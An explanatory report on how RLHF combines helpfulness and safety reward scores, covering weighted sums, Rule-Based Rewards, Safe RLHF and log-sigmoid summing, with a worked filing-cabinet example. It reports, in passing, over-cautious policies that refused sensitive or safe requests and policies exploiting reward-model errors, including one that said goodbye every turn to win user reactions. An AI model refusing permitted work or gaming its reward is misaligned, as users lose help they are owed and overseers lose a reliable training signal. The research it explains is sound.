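# How helpfulness and safety reward scores are combined when training language models

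## Background: two reward models and one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a numerical score. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A chat assistant has to be useful and avoid causing harm, and developers often train a separate reward model for each goal. The training algorithm takes only one score per answer, however, so every such system needs a rule for combining the two scores. That rule determines how training treats an answer that scores very well on one goal and badly on the other.

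RLHF starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. A language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and the 2009 calendar. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions and answers. This report concerns the next two stages, in which developers fit a scorer to human comparisons and then optimise the model against it. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this pattern, using about 33,000 prompts for the scorer and 31,000 for the optimisation. Companies have since added other stages, notably reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check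 the result. Helpfulness and safety can't be checked this way, so they still depend on learned scorers.

### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response to imitate, and that people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Their running example is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. An RLHF dataset contains many thousands of such records, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

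The scorer, or reward model, is usually a language model with its last layer replaced: where the original layer predicted the next word, a small new layer outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for that number, the raw score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. It has no upper or lower limit. What ties it to the comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assigns each response a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

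$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training consists of choosing the network's weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

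averaged over the dataset. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the model predicts the human choice with probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A tie costs 0.69. If the chosen response trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round do most to change it.

Only differences between scores enter this formula. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons cannot fix where zero lies, and the offset may vary from prompt to prompt. This is harmless if a developer only subtracts scores from each other, but it matters if they apply a nonlinear function to the score, because the result then depends on where zero is. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) choose a reference response for each prompt that counts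 as good enough, and subtract its score from the score of each response. The sigmoid of this centred score is the probability that a judge would prefer the response to the reference.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether such probabilities are reliable by comparing them with crowdworkers' choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. However, accuracy dropped on pairs in which both responses scored highly, and optimisation pushes the language model to produce such high-scoring responses.

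### From a score to a changed model

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make similar responses more or less likely. RLHF has commonly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Each episode consists of one prompt and one complete response, and the reward model scores the response at the end.

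Maximising the score and nothing else would go wrong even with a perfect reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under that goal puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. In practice the text loses fluency and variety well before that point. Real reward models are also imperfect, and a policy under strong pressure drifts towards responses that exploit their errors. The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the policy at the start of the training, $\pi_0$. Training then maximises, on average over prompts,

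$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(x,y)\big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $u$ is the reward that training uses, which may be the raw score or some function of it. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the responses that the current policy produces. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start therefore incurs a penalty of $2.3\gamma$. The higher the constant $\gamma$, the less the policy moves away from its starting point to increase the reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still contained such a penalty in 2026.

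This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\gamma\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in a few lines, substitutes this formula into the objective. What comes out is $\gamma\ln Z(x) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

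Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_0 \mid x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_0)}{\gamma}\right)\frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0 \mid x)}.$$

A difference in reward between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities. With $\gamma=1$, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies the starting ratio by 2.7, and scoring two points higher multiplies it by 7.4. Halving $\gamma$ squares these factors. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its score.

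Wang and colleagues illustrate a side effect of the exponential with two very good responses. Suppose judges would prefer one to the reference response 99% of the time and the other 99.9% of the time, a difference few readers would notice. The raw scores still differ by 2.3 points, so with $\gamma=1$, training on them multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about ten.

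The formula describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum, but actual runs can stop far short of that. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient on the divergence penalty to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With that coefficient, a one-point reward advantage over another response would in theory multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$, which no finite run approaches. The formula is still a good guide to which responses a reward favours, and roughly how strongly.

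### Sigmoid, logit and log-sigmoid

Three functions recur in the rules for combining scores. The sigmoid, defined above, maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse, the logit, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, maps a probability back to the unbounded scale, so a preference probability of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of about 2.2 points. The log-sigmoid score is the natural logarithm of the sigmoid and is never positive.

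| Score $z$ | Sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ | Log-sigmoid $\ln\sigma(z)$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| +1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| +2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| +4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |

The logit converts values in the middle column of the table back to those in the left. The log-sigmoid, in the right-hand column, rises faster at low scores than at high ones. Raising a score from −4 to −2 adds 1.89 to the log-sigmoid, almost the full two points, while raising it from +2 to +4 adds 0.11. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The reward model's loss is a log-sigmoid with its sign reversed, and it measures how well the model fits the comparisons. In a combining rule, the log-sigmoid instead changes the reward that the policy receives.

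### Why two scorers, and why one number

Researchers call the second objective "harmlessness" or "safety" and mean nearly the same thing by both. For example, Meta trained Llama 2's safety reward model partly on Anthropic's "harmless" data (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*).

The first reason to treat helpfulness and safety separately is that people judge them in different tasks. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers ask for help with ordinary tasks and pick the more helpful of two responses. In a separate collection, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The two tasks have different instructions, prompts and ideal responses. A flat "I can't answer that" probably earns an excellent score on a red-teaming prompt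 but is useless to someone who wants help with a letter. Anthropic kept the two collections separate in its later work on *Constitutional AI* (2022), where an AI model replaced people in judging harmlessness.

Judgements of helpfulness and safety conflict measurably. A reward model trained on only one of the two datasets predicted choices in the other significantly worse than chance.

A single reward model can still score both qualities. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of both datasets, and these learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it was not. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. When the team raised the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. However, a single scorer makes the trade-off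 hard to see, because it is set by the proportions of the data. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the resulting policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution and recommended therapy to users who voiced the slightest displeasure. The team attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly corrected it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. With two scorers, the developer can see both scores for each response and can change the balance without training a new reward model.

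The two scores still have to be combined into one number, because the learning algorithm needs a single signal for whether to raise or lower the probability of each sampled response, and by how much. If the helpfulness model gives a response a high score and the safety model gives it a low one, the rule for combining the scores determines the net effect.

The raw score is also not the obvious quantity to use for that decision. Bai and colleagues used it, but wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so beyond precedent and simplicity, and expected that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst outputs. If there is only one reward model, replacing its score with any increasing function of that score changes how sharply training separates responses but not how they rank. When two scores are added, however, transforming them this way first can change which response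 ranks highest.

### Three responses to one borderline request

To compare the rules, suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key and gives no hint of whose cabinet it is. The model could give a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. The full answer explains step by step how to pick the lock. The partial answer explains how to order a replacement key and when to call a locksmith, but not how to pick the lock. The scores below are invented for illustration and centred so that, on each objective, zero means as good as the reference response, which here is a middling answer from the starting model.

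| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Sigmoid of helpfulness | Sigmoid of safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | +4 | −2 | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| Partial answer | +1 | +1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Refusal | −2 | +4 | 0.119 | 0.982 |

A judge of helpfulness would thus prefer the full answer to the reference 98% of the time, and a judge of safety would prefer it 12% of the time. The partial answer beats the reference fairly often on both helpfulness and safety. The refusal usually beats the reference on safety but rarely on helpfulness.

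Suppose the starting model gives only these three responses, each a third of the time, and $\gamma=1$. A model trained to the optimum on the helpfulness score alone would give the full answer 95% of the time and the refusal 0.2% of the time. Training on the safety score alone would swap these two percentages. Either model would give the partial answer only 4.7% of the time, although it is the only response that scores above zero on both objectives.

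## Adding raw scores with weights, and how one objective pays for another

The simplest way to turn two scores into one is a weighted average. Write $h$ for a response's raw helpfulness score and $s$ for its raw safety score, and choose a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$u = w\,h + (1-w)\,s.$$

With $w=0.7$, a point of helpfulness counts a little more than twice as much as a point of safety. The rule needs no reference response, because only the differences between responses' scores matter.

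If one response is a point less safe than another, it needs $(1-w)/w$ extra points of helpfulness to get the same reward. That is 1 point at $w=0.5$, 0.43 at $w=0.7$ and 2.33 at $w=0.3$. The amount does not depend on the response's existing scores. A fall in safety from +4 to +3, which few readers would notice, takes as much extra helpfulness to offset as a fall from −4 to −5, which makes a bad response worse.

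Raw scores also have no upper limit, so a high enough helpfulness score can offset any amount of harm. With equal weights, a response that scores +52 on helpfulness and −50 on safety gets the same total, +2, as the partial answer to the filing-cabinet question, which scores +1 on each. Reward models rarely produce such extreme scores for ordinary text, but training tends to exploit their errors, and a mistakenly high score on one objective can then offset a real failure on the other.

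### The three responses under a weighted sum

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Reward at $w=0.3$ | Reward at $w=0.5$ | Reward at $w=0.7$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | +4 | −2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Partial answer | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | −2 | +4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Each response's two scores add up to 2, so weighting both by 0.5 gives all three responses a reward of 1. The full answer has the highest reward when $w$ is above 0.5, and the refusal does when $w$ is below 0.5. The partial answer never has the highest reward alone, because its reward is always 1 and the other two rewards, $6w-2$ and $4-6w$, average 1, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

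The KL penalty makes this outcome less extreme but still favors the same response. If the starting model gives each response a third of the time and $\gamma=1$, the best policy at $w=0.5$ is the starting policy itself. At $w=0.7$, the best policy gives the full answer 72% of the time, the partial answer 22% and the refusal under 7%. At $w=0.3$, the percentages for the full answer and the refusal are swapped. With this starting model, no choice of $w$ or $\gamma$ raises the partial answer's share above one third.

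The exact tie occurs because the invented scores lie on a straight line. If the partial answer scored +1.5 on both objectives, it would win for any weight between 0.42 and 0.58. If it scored +0.5 on both, it would lose at every weight, although it would still be the only response above zero on both.

A model that always gives the partial answer earns the same average reward, whatever the weight, as one that chooses at random between the full answer and the refusal with equal probability. Both models average 1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, because the second scores 4 half the time and −2 the other half on each objective, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Users would hardly consider the two models equal, though, since the second gives half of them instructions for picking a lock that may belong to someone else and gives the other half no help.

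The KL penalty does distinguish between the two models, but it favours the coin toss. If the starting model gives each of the three answers with probability one third, the penalty is $\gamma\ln 3$, or about $1.10\gamma$, for always giving the partial answer, and $\gamma\ln 1.5$, or about $0.41\gamma$, for the coin toss, which keeps more of the starting model's variety.

### When one scorer has a wider spread

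The weights describe the balance between the objectives only if the two scorers' scores have the same spread. Suppose a different helpfulness model ranks the three responses in the same order but with gaps twice as large, at +8, +2 and −4. With $w=0.5$, the rewards become 3, 1.5 and 0, so the full answer gets clearly the highest reward even though the weights are equal. The developer would have to lower $w$ to one third to restore the tie.

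In theory, the Bradley-Terry model gives both scales the same unit, but the gap between two responses' scores reflects how much the judges agree. If 99 of 100 judges find one response more helpful, the gap in helpfulness scores approaches 4.6 points. If only 70 of 100 agree on which response is safer, the gap in safety scores approaches 0.85. A weighted sum therefore gives more influence to the objective on which judges agree more, which may not be the more important one.

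Training settings also change the spread of scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained their scorers in three rounds and penalised large scores only in the second and third. This penalty pulls scores towards zero, so the same weights could have a different effect from one round to the next. In 2026 experiments with group-normalised rewards, changing the weights often failed to change a model's priorities.

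### Weighted mixing in practice

Bai and colleagues used a single reward model in 2022, so the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in its training data set the balance that $w$ sets in a weighted sum. Their early policies were over-cautious and resemble the refusal in the example. Anthropic also trained models on the helpfulness comparisons alone, and *Constitutional AI* reports that the models trained on both kinds of data were significantly more harmless.

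Meta used explicit weights and tested the result on users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and trained it against three reward models. The helpfulness and safety models learned from comparisons by expert annotators. The third estimated the probability that a user would react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team assembled a million training examples, 10% of which had hearts.

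Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every run, while the weight on Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Raising the Love weight reduced safety's share of the total weight from 30% to 27% and then to 23%. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, and the weights set how strongly each task counted in training, whereas the formula above averages scores for the same response. The tasks still trained a single network, so gains on one could come at the expense of another.

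In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% over the baseline, and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to 19%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the weight of 0.1 and by 16% at 0.3. Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount in both versions. One likely reason is that users seldom react to refusals with Love, so the Love model tended to give even appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the team relied on the safety reward to offset the bias.

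The model also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a Love reaction. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn while the user was still continuing the conversation. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited this behaviour. For future work, they suggested replacing linear mixing with a method that rewards Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then earn credit only where a user might reasonably expect one.

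They attribute the trade-off to a fixed amount of optimisation that the objectives have to share. This fits an early result from Bai and colleagues, who found that reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

Researchers were still adding weighted terms in late 2026. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on harmful requests with the reward

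$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + \alpha_1 R_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{consistent}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{useful}}.$$

GPT-4o scored each term from 0 to 1. The terms cover whether the model examines the request for risks, whether its output is free of harmful content, whether the answer follows from the thinking, and whether a refusal includes constructive advice. All the weights were 1 by default.

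Bounded terms limit how much a high score on one objective can offset a low score on another, but they don't prevent it. The formula alone gives 3 points to a response with zero for harmlessness and full marks on every other term, and only 2.8 to a response with 0.7 on every term. The grading instructions reduce this problem by making some of the scores in the sum depend on a safety condition. For harmlessness, the grader awards half a point for avoiding harm, and awards another half for being useful only if the answer has earned the first. Under another instruction, for requests that merely look dangerous, the whole score is zero if the answer contains anything harmful.

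Sun and colleagues also varied the weights. Ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 for the last three terms made training unstable and lowered the final scores, while equal weights gave the steadiest training and the best results on two tests of resistance to harmful requests. They show this comparison only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The effect of removing a term is clearer. On the WildJailbreak test, a model with 7 billion parameters withstood 98.4% of attacks when trained with all the terms, 66.4% without the harmlessness term, and 93.2% without the consistency term.

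To reduce excessive caution, the team added harmless training prompts that resemble harmful ones, with a separate reward for answering them, instead of adjusting weights. Trained without any such prompts, the model refused 48% of harmless requests on average across three test sets. Adding them cut refusals to 22% and lowered the average safety result from 99.0% to 96.1%. To protect mathematics and coding, the team compared the direction in which the safety reward would push the network with the direction that would improve reasoning. Where the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety update, so that for small steps, improving safety could not worsen reasoning.

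### What the right weight can reach

With a weighted sum, a developer who knows which efficient pair of average helpfulness and average safety they want can always find a weight that makes it optimal. A pair is efficient if no policy can improve one average without lowering the other. The argument starts from the fact that any two policies can be mixed by following the first some fraction of the time and the second otherwise. The mixture's averages lie on the straight line between those of the two original policies, so the set of achievable pairs is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Every efficient pair therefore has a straight line through it with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line corresponds to a weight $w$ at which no policy earns a higher average reward than one that achieves the pair.

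This argument assumes that only average scores matter. In the filing-cabinet example, the line for $w=0.5$ passes through all three responses, so the partial answer only ties with the coin toss for the best weighted score. If the partial answer scored +0.5 on both objectives, it would not be efficient, because the coin toss has better averages on both. Someone who cares about what each user receives could still reasonably prefer the partial answer, but no weight expresses that preference.

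The argument also assumes that any possible policy can be chosen, whereas a developer trains a neural network. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the problem with the KL penalty is concave in the policy but not in the network's parameters. Concavity rules out inferior local peaks, so without it the network may fail to reach the optimum that the right weight defines.

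### Fitting the weights: Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI tried computing the weights from examples of good and bad responses. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept a reward model trained on helpfulness alone and added a safety term built from many small judgements:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are probabilities, estimated by a grader language model, that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it apologises, refuses, or criticises the user. A set of rules specifies which combinations are desirable for each type of request. For example, the ideal response is a brief refusal without a lecture if the user wants advice on committing a crime, but it complies if the user wants help classifying a hateful text.

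To fit the weights, the team used about 6,700 prompts, each with four generated responses of known quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. For every pair in which response $a$ ranks above response $b$, the fit minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big),$$

which reaches zero once the better response leads by at least one point. The helpfulness score is part of $R_{\text{total}}$, so the fit takes its spread into account. If the helpfulness model favours the forbidden content by 5 points, the safety term has to favour the refusal by 6 before the loss disappears. With about 20 features for each type of request, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

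Fitting the weights would not be enough to rank the partial answer first in the filing-cabinet example, because no weights on $h$ and $s$ do so. The sum in OpenAI's method includes some features that each depend on several qualities at once. One is the probability that the response belongs to the class "ideal", which the method computes by multiplying the grader's estimates for the individual requirements and then rescaling across classes. One failed requirement lowers that product however well the response does on the others.

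Researchers on the team compared three large models without knowing which was which. One was trained only on helpfulness data, another also on safety comparisons from human annotators, and the third with the rule-based reward.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
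| Added human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human safety data produced the safest model, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. The model trained with the rule-based reward was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. The comparison depends partly on the quality of the human data. The first model Mu and colleagues trained with human data refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few of the annotators' examples showed a refusal as the wrong response. They had to correct the dataset before using it as a baseline.

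An experiment in the appendix comes close to a direct test of how much the scale of the weights matters. The team replaced the fitted weights with hand-set ones, running from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them all by ten while keeping the helpfulness model the same. In a medium-sized model, the tenfold increase raised the share of responses without disallowed content from 96.2% to 98.6% and lowered compliance with safe requests from 90.3% to 87.7%. (The appendix table appears to have these two column headings swapped, so the figures here follow the paper's discussion.) The share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. At the smaller scale, the safety term was evidently strong enough to produce refusals but too weak to control their style. With the fitted weights, 94.5% of responses had no disallowed content and the model complied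 with 93.7% of safe requests, so the hand-set weights made the model safer at both scales but also made it refuse more safe requests.

Fitting the weights does not guarantee the right order for responses unlike those used in the fit. The features are probabilities, so the safety term is bounded once the weights are fixed, but the helpfulness score is not. A response whose helpfulness is overrated by enough could still get the highest combined score.

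### Letting the weight move: Safe RLHF

Deciding how much harm is tolerable may be easier than deciding how much weight to give safety. Dai and colleagues therefore maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and the weight was set automatically during training.

Setting a limit requires a score with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone do not provide. Annotators in this project first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A cost model learned from the safety labels and the harmlessness rankings. Its score $C$ is higher for more harmful responses, and the labels push it below zero for safe responses and above zero for unsafe ones. Apart from the choice of zero, the cost is the safety score with its sign reversed, $s=-C$.

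The first version of the goal was to maximise average helpfulness while keeping $C\le 0$ for every response to every prompt. If zero marks the boundary of safety in the filing-cabinet example, this goal rules out the full answer, whose cost is +2, and favours the partial answer, which is the more helpful of the other two. Dai and colleagues judged it hard to guarantee $C\le 0$ for every response with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The average had to be at most 0 in their first round and at most −3 in later rounds.

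The standard way to handle such a limit is to charge for breaking it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, writes the resulting reward as $r-\lambda(c-d)$, where $d$ is the permitted average cost and $\lambda$ is the price of a point of harm. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every response and does not affect their order. Safe RLHF also divides the training signal by $1+\lambda$, which gives

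$$\frac{h-\lambda C}{1+\lambda} = w\,h+(1-w)\,s, \qquad w=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

At any given moment, then, the method trains on a weighted sum. What differs is that the weight changes during training, according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which a running average of the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose $\lambda=1$, so that helpfulness and safety count equally, with $\alpha=0.04$ as in the later rounds. If the average cost is 5 points over the limit, the next step raises $\lambda$ to 1.22 and lowers the weight on helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.45. Once the average is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and helpfulness regains influence. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for multimodal models.

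Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. According to human raters, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating for helpfulness, a score computed from the raters' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points.

To test whether changing the weight during training mattered, the team also trained with the reward $h-\nu C$, keeping $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest values and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. The values 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the results appear only as points on a chart.

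This comparison does not show that a fixed weight is inherently worse. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that one constant $\lambda$ solves the problem with a limit on average harm, provided that some policy stays strictly inside the limit and the objective includes the KL penalty. They call this constant a shadow price for harm. Average harm never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a simple search finds the right value by raising $\lambda$ when average harm is above the limit and lowering it when average harm is below.

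Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea without retraining. They sampled several responses from a fixed model with 3 billion parameters and kept the one with the highest $h-\lambda C$. With a Llama model, they selected $\lambda=0.6$ because smaller values exceeded the limit and larger ones met it but lost more helpfulness than necessary. Still, a model trained with Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of all the methods they compared. The advantage over fixed weights in the 2023 experiment may therefore have come from finding a good weight that was not among the seven tested, from changing the weight during training, or from both.

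Their results also give a reason for caution about using language models as judges. When GPT-4o-mini rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores of dedicated reward and cost models. A judge that largely merges the two qualities measures the trade-off between them poorly. Dai and colleagues used a different judge with different instructions, but their comparison of weights relied on the same kind of assessment.

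A weight that changes during training can also fail to settle. When the model becomes harmful, the weight on harm rises and the model becomes more cautious. The weight then falls, and the model becomes more harmful again. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified problem in which one side adjusts $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but if both sides take simultaneous steps of size $\alpha$, every step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, and they spiral outwards. Existing guarantees often apply to the average over all training steps, whereas a company deploys the model from the last step. Li and colleagues propose updates based on a prediction of the other side's next move. They prove that these updates converge when training can choose any policy, and come close to the solution when the policy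 is a neural network. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, likewise describes weak compliance with limits and unstable oscillation as common problems of methods that penalize violations.

### What an average limit still allows

Even when cost is weighted correctly and training is stable, Safe RLHF lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. The first round's limit was an average cost of at most 0. A model that gives the full lock-picking answer two thirds of the time and refuses the rest of the time meets this limit, with an average cost of exactly 0. Its average helpfulness is 2, twice that of a model that always gives the partial answer. If we ignore the KL penalty, the average limit therefore permits and even favours a policy that the original limit on every response would have forbidden. With a tighter limit of −3, the model can still give the full answer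 one time in six if it refuses the other five.

The same offsetting can happen between prompts. The average covers the whole training set, which in this project included prompts unrelated to safety, so a very safe answer to a question about gardening can offset a harmful answer to a question about weapons.

Chittepu and colleagues make a related objection, that controlling only the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. One of two alternatives they describe from their own group, HC-RLHF (2025), replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee of safety. This reduces the risk that a developer accepts an unsafe model because a limited sample of its responses looked safe. But if the guarantee still applies to an average, good responses can still offset bad ones.

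RAD, from 2026, addresses the offsetting more directly by constraining the whole distribution of costs. One way is to require that the new model exceed each level of harm no more often than a chosen reference model does. If the reference always gave the partial answer, this requirement would rule out the two-thirds mixture, because the mixture produces a response with a cost of +2 most of the time and the reference never does.

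## Summing log-sigmoid scores: why the sum behaves like "helpful and safe"

To limit how far helpfulness can offset harm, Wang and colleagues pass each of the two scores through the log-sigmoid curve before adding them:

$$u(x,y)=\ln\sigma\big(r_h(x,y)-r_h^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)+\ln\sigma\big(r_s(x,y)-r_s^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Here $r_h$ and $r_s$ are the raw helpfulness and safety scores. The terms marked "ref" are the scores of a reference response to the same prompt, and each objective may use a different reference response. Because the curve is almost flat at high scores, a response that already scores well above the helpfulness reference gains very little reward from becoming more helpful.

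A 2023 workshop paper by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, *Reward Model Aggregation*, had already proposed combining reward models through logical operations and stressed the choice of reference values. The 2024 paper derives the rule from a stated goal for training.

### Working back from the goal

Take one objective first. Let $G=1$ mean that a response is good. Judges can disagree about this, so $p(G=1\mid x,y)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The goal is a model whose responses look like the good responses of the starting model. Bayes' rule gives their distribution:

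$$p(y\mid x,G=1)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y)}{p(G=1\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so each response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times its chance of being good. One slow way to sample from this distribution is to draw responses from the starting model until a judge accepts one. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as the simplest way to imitate an updated model without retraining.

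Wang and colleagues add an exponent that controls how strongly goodness counts:

$$\pi^{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(G=1\mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma=1$, this is the filtered distribution. When $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the chance that the response is good is squared, as if two judges had to approve it independently.

Training with a KL penalty has the exact solution $\pi^*\propto\pi_0\exp(u/\gamma)$. For this to equal the target, $\exp(u/\gamma)$ has to be proportional to $p(G=1\mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$, and so

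$$u(x,y)=\ln p(G=1\mid x,y),$$

apart from a constant for each prompt, which drops out when the probabilities are made to add up to one. The logarithm is there to cancel the exponential in the solution.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives the KL-penalised objective from a similar starting point, a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is optimal. The derivation has to assume that rewards are never positive, because the exponential of the reward stands for a probability and cannot exceed 1. The logarithm of a probability always meets this condition, but a raw score of +4 does not, because its exponential is about 55.

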